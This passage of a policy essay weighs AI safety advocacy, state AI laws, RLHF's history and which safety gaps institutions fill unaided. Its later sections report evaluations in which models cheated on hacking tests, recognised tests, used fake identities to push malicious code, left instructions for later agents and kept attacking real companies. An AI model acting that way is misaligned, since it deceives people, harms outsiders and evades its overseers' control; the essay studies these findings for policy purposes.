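His argument also has a problem with timing. If moderate harms would have alerted the public without any campaigners, the laws proposed in response would still have met opposition. Companies lobbied hard over the European Union's AI Act before SB 1047 existed, and investors with billions at stake have reason to resist regulation without being provoked. The advocates can't have created most of the interests behind the opposition, though they may have brought it forward and given opponents a useful insult.

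### The laws that passed

Events since December 2024 partly contradict Leicht. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. One of the group's leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used the group's work in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 1047's failure therefore led fairly directly to a law within a year.

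New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, after negotiating smaller fines and a text closer to California's. Neither state went as far as the advocates had wanted in 2024, as we would expect if their opponents had become strong enough to weaken a law but not to stop it.

Opponents of AI regulation did organise. Their allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In August, Andreessen's investment firm helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. So did Greg Brockman, who had told Musk in 2015 that he wanted "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

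Moderate harms have since arrived, much as Leicht expected. In 2026 Mythos alarmed officials and AI agents broke into outside companies, but the federal government responded with voluntary arrangements. Leicht could reasonably blame an opposition that had been practising since 2024 for this. But most of the votes against the ten-year ban came from politicians who had never campaigned about AI catastrophe, and many wanted to protect children or artists. Politics also affected the testing institute he considered a safer investment, as the White House removed its director over his ties to Anthropic.

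The clearest harm from the advocates' reputation is small, a possible short delay to the June 2026 testing order. The opposition may also have prevented a stronger federal law, which would be a much greater harm, but nobody knows whether Congress would have passed one without that opposition.

### What is left of the credit?

If we consider only policy work and take the laboratories' existence as given, the opposition that advocates provoked probably reduces the credit they deserve but doesn't eliminate it. A plausible guess is a reduction of 10% to 25%. The reduction should be close to zero for the chip controls, which officials prepared quietly before the campaigns began, and largest for binding laws on developers.

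Counting early advocates' influence on the AI laboratories could change their estimated net effect from beneficial to harmful. As a rough guess, without the advocates there is a 30 per cent chance that frontier AI would have developed on the same schedule, a 50 per cent chance that it would be a year behind, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be three years behind. The expected speed-up is therefore 1.1 years, about the same as several of the speed-ups for safeguards. Subtracting one from the other would not give the net effect, because faster AI brings forward every danger, including those that no safeguard yet covers.

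Suppose the advocates' policy work cut the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, but they also brought AI forward by about 1.1 years. If each extra year of preparation would have cut the chance by 0.2 points, their net effect was to lower it by about 0.3 points. If a year would have cut it by a full point, they raised it by 0.6. The break-even value is about 0.45 points a year, and nobody can estimate the value of a year precisely enough to tell whether it is higher or lower than that. The founders should also get some credit for how their companies behave, since laboratories without their worries might not have tested models for dangerous abilities or let governments do so. But competition between three such laboratories may have used up much of the time that their caution was supposed to provide.

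The uncertainty about the laboratories matters less for most current decisions. A funder who pays for policy work in late 2026 can't undo the founding of OpenAI and probably won't speed AI up much. But the uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone asked to invest in another laboratory because its founders are worried about safety.

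## Which gaps do institutions fill on their own, and which do they leave?

The cases of chip controls, model security and government testing suggest five conditions under which institutions are likely to fill a gap by default. The cases are too few to prove a general rule, and each condition has counterexamples, so the conditions are best used as a checklist for guessing which gaps institutions will fill.

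### Five conditions

Institutions are more likely to fill a gap if an agency or company already does similar work, because it has the staff, money and legal authority. NIST, for example, could move from testing face recognition to grading language models. But an existing agency isn't always enough. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and governments have long had agencies for dealing with such threats. President Trump's AI plan mentioned this kind of screening. But screening is still not compulsory, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, the French AI safety centre.

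Institutions are also more likely to fill a gap when they would suffer the harm themselves, because they then benefit from preventing it. This is why AI companies are better at protecting their models from competitors than at preventing harm to outsiders. Even with this incentive, Google failed to stop an engineer from copying its valuable chip designs for about a year.

A visible incident can make a known problem urgent, if it happens early enough to leave time to respond. But people can draw different lessons from it, or none. After somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, Meta published the weights of the next one. An incident isn't always necessary, since a fixed deadline was enough to make companies repair the year 2000 bug.

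Managers and ministers prefer tasks with measurable results, because they can set targets, pay contractors to meet them and show that the money achieved something. AI companies' own safety practices are a counterexample, because gaps remain even though the practices are measured. The French nonprofit SaferAI publishes scores for them, and the highest, Anthropic's, is 35 per cent. A company that copied the best of each practice in the industry would score 59 per cent, so every developer can see improvements that a competitor has made and it has not.

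Finally, somebody has to know how to do the work. An institution with money can hire people who do, as the British government did when it recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But even when skilled people are available, they may not get the time to do it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI control researcher quoted in the CeSIA essay, used to think that preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals would take a brilliant insight. He now thinks that roughly 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother to adopt.

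### Training models from human feedback

One safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to meet almost all of these conditions. A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it helpful or polite, so developers ask people to compare several of its answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

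Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, worked on RLHF because he thought any simple plan for making AI safe would involve people judging what a model does. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI in 2017. At the time, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many safety researchers, thought human judgements were too expensive to use for training AI. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people rather than simulated feedback, and the first project was surprisingly successful. An early trial with language models looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team at OpenAI, and that team finished its first language-model project in 2019.

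The commercial motive for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was weak in 2017, when hardly any company made money from language models, but it was strong by 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, using less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to train GPT-3. For the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model. Safety researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the extra resources and lost performance involved in making a model behave as intended. RLHF had a low alignment tax and produced models that customers wanted.

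In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) said that companies would definitely have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sooner or later. His team started before the method mattered much commercially, and others would have done the work once it did. He thought that simply training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so companies also had a substitute.

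Oliver Habryka of LessWrong disagreed in the comments. He attributed most of ChatGPT's recent huge success to RLHF, and asked why, if the method was so obviously profitable, no other company trying to build more capable AI had set up its own version. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded more because its chat interface was free and convenient, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also expected another OpenAI researcher, John Schulman, would have built something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was concerned about safety too, so his team couldn't show what a purely commercial company would have done.

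DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is better evidence that a few people carried the idea of training chatbots from human feedback between companies than that companies discovered it separately, so it is not clearly the independent case Habryka wanted. DeepMind presented Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out (DeepMind, 2022). In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explained that the company considered Sparrow a research project that was not ready for release. Irving had moved to DeepMind after leading the work on human feedback at OpenAI.

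The two sides also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the substitutes for RLHF were not good enough to sell. Another reader thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF had not shown some of the same faults. Either way, it seems unlikely that RLHF would have gone unused for long, because a company whose chatbot threatens its customers has an urgent reason to find out what they prefer. A reasonable guess is that without the early advocates, a large company would have adopted RLHF a year or two later than OpenAI did.

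One critic said that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters," and that most progress in science and engineering makes this kind of difference. The early start was supposed to let researchers move on to harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't easily check. Christiano thought the best argument against his own impact was that most of these follow-up methods didn't work well on the models of the time. Some needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became useful. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to the companies and worked on something else in the meantime.

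RLHF teaches a model to produce answers that people like, and customers notice the improvement. But an answer can look good and still be wrong or harmful, and the person rating it may never find out. Customers won't complain about a fault they can't see, so a company has much less commercial reason to look for it. Companies would probably have developed RLHF on their own, but there is little reason to think they would also have developed a way to catch a model that deceives its raters.

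### Tests for deception and loss of control

Losing control of an AI system means it acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop it. In 2026 the most visible public work on this was British. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its research covers whether models behave as intended and how to control those that don't. The UK government also pays for outside research on loss of control through its Alignment Project. By February the programme had £27 million from the government and its partners and had chosen 60 projects to support.

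*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated a model's use as a research assistant at an AI company to test whether it would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could tell tests from real use when asked, so a model disposed to hide its behaviour might be able to detect when to do so. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) applied two kinds of test to four newer Claude models. One gave the model opportunities to sabotage the research without prompting it to. The other placed the model partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would continue.

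Models also break the rules of ordinary tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking exercises in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 8 to 14 per cent of attempts, for example by searching for the answers online. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. An agency that only counts solved exercises could therefore overestimate a model's capability and not notice that it is untrustworthy.

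More seriously, UK AISI disclosed in August that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 tests (Gökmen, *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing*, 2026). One agent invented several identities to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer refused to approve the code, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Another agent left instructions and accounts online, which later agents found and used. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and removed some safeguards, but nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone.

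Companies also reacted to the summer's incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. One of its models, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also noticed, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased model stopped, and Anthropic thought even that one had gone too far.

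Incidents can therefore make companies spend time on loss of control, but they don't determine what the companies do about it. By December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that developers had moved quickly to lock their systems down, while the ability to detect a loss of control had fallen behind. Stronger barriers are the natural response to a break-out, but they are less useful against a model that stays within its permissions and does the wrong thing without being noticed.

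Early advocates still do much of the work that commercial motives leave out. Irving is now UK AISI's chief scientist, so its research doesn't show what a government would do without such people. In October the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, had a new test of how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's designers, said the recent incidents had made his work more urgent, and that this might mean putting off longer-term scientific questions in favour of practical measurements. If alarm leads a nonprofit founded to prevent catastrophe to put off longer-term questions, it will probably narrow the attention of companies and ministries even more.

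### Governments' own use of AI, and slow changes in AI values

A government that uses AI to choose military targets or watch its citizens may need someone to check how it does so. The agency that understands the system best is usually the one using it, and it has little reason to publish its own mistakes. The people harmed may be foreigners or may never learn that AI was involved. Auditors, courts and legislatures exist to check governments and might fill this gap, but they need expert staff and access to secret systems. The GAO could test commercial chatbots in 2026 without anyone's permission, but an auditor needs permission to test a classified military system.

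In 2023, Barnett expected governments to deal with deceptive AI by default but doubted that they would deal with *value drift*, in which the values of AI systems slowly move away from human ones. No agency is responsible for it, no company loses money from it this year, and there may never be a single event that alarms people. Barnett thought institutions were more likely to neglect a problem if it was hard to notice. One reader answered that there seemed to be little useful to do about value drift now, so a neglected gap can still be a poor choice for someone who wants to help.

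The table applies the five conditions to these gaps. The ratings are judgements.

| Condition | Human feedback (by 2022) | Tests for deception | Checks on governments' use of AI | Value drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone already does similar work | Yes | Yes in Britain, less clearly elsewhere | Partly | No |
| The harm falls on whoever must act | Yes | Partly | Rarely | No |
| A visible incident in time | Yes, soon after | Yes, in 2026 | Often secret | Unlikely |
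| Success can be measured | Mostly | Poorly, since models may recognise tests | Partly | No |
| The skills exist | Yes | In few people | Partly | Hardly |

### How to judge a new gap

Someone deciding whether to work on a gap can make four estimates:

- The default date, when a working measure would exist without their help. The best evidence is what the likely owner has already budgeted for, drafted or started to hire people for.
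- The date by which the measure is needed.
- The preparation time, from the decision to act until the measure works. Subtracting it from the date of need gives the last safe date to start.
- The chance that the default version will leave out the important part, as Executive Order 14409 did for anyone worried about more than hacking.

The speed-up formula gives a value for each year gained, but a measure with a deadline has to be ready and adequate by a particular date. The chance of that equals the chance that the default version arrives in time multiplied by the chance that it includes the important part.

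In a hypothetical example set at the end of 2026, a team can work on only one of two gaps. The first is the lack of a way for banks to detect criminals who imitate customers' voices with AI. Banks lose money to such fraud, can count their losses, and already employ people to prevent it. The second is the lack of a test for whether AI systems doing research inside a company are secretly sabotaging it. A company would probably look for careless errors first, and might not start testing for deliberate sabotage until it had discovered a case.

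| | Imitated voices | Secret sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Preparation time | 1 year | 3 years |
| Last safe date to start | End of 2028 | End of 2026 |
| Chance the default version is ready in time | 90% | 40% |
| Chance it leaves out the important part | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of adequate protection without the team | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Chance with the team | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% |
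| Gain | 9 points | 26 points |

The team should leave the detection of imitated voices to the banks and work on sabotage, unless failing to detect imitated voices would do nearly three times as much harm as failing to detect sabotage. The team can check on the banks at the end of 2028 and still have time to help if they have done nothing, but it can't safely delay work on the test for sabotage. Even if it couldn't make that test arrive any sooner and only reduced the chance of a bad version from 60 to 30 per cent, it would gain 12 points, more than it could gain at the banks.

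The weakest estimate is usually the team's chance of success. If nobody has a useful idea about a gap, as may be true of value drift, the team will barely change the chance of adequate protection, however neglected the gap is.

### When governments are not interested

Institutions can take longer to fill a gap on their own when politicians lose interest. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, but by early 2025 its successor in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. Later that year, Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggested three things to do in such periods.

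Advocates can try to raise interest by persuading officials directly or informing the public. They can also take the level of interest as given and look for measures that serve the government's other goals. Her examples include using AI to develop vaccines, which could also protect people from a disease designed with AI, and preparing for cyberattacks on essential services. She insisted that the overlap must be genuine and that advocates shouldn't disguise a safety measure as something else. Or they can write proposals that have no chance now and keep them ready until an incident or a new AI ability changes people's minds. She would like different organisations to pursue all three approaches at once.

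The second approach suits gaps that already meet some of the five conditions, but advocates who rely on it will tend to get the parts that officials wanted anyway. The third approach is better suited to tests for deception. Whittlestone expected that an incident might revive interest within months. Mythos and the break-ins revived it in 2026, somewhat later than that.

The CeSIA essay makes a stronger objection to waiting. An official who has never heard of a danger won't recognise an early sign of it, and can't prepare a response in the few weeks when everyone is paying attention. The essay estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Changing someone's mind usually takes many conversations, but institutions that colleagues described as "already covered" had sometimes heard a single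 talk in 2023. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 mentioned "cyber" and one mentioned "takeover". On this view, an institution may fail to act because advocates assumed it would act without them and stayed away.

The writer runs an organisation that does this kind of persuasion and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Counting words is also a crude test, because a submission can discuss a danger under another name. Interest is growing, though. By the essay's count, 40 current members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number has been doubling about every five and a half months. The essay doesn't show how much of that growth came from advocates rather than the news.

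The objection is still a good reason to count persuasion and training as part of the preparation time, and to ask whether a default date assumes that other advocates will keep working. The objection matters less for the banks, which would notice their losses without being told, than for a gap that takes years of practice to fill. UK AISI had hired 23 researchers by February 2024, after about four months of recruiting, and had more than 30 that May. Two years later it had the staff and tests to catch an agent deceiving a real person. A government that started hiring only after that incident would have started where Britain was in 2023.
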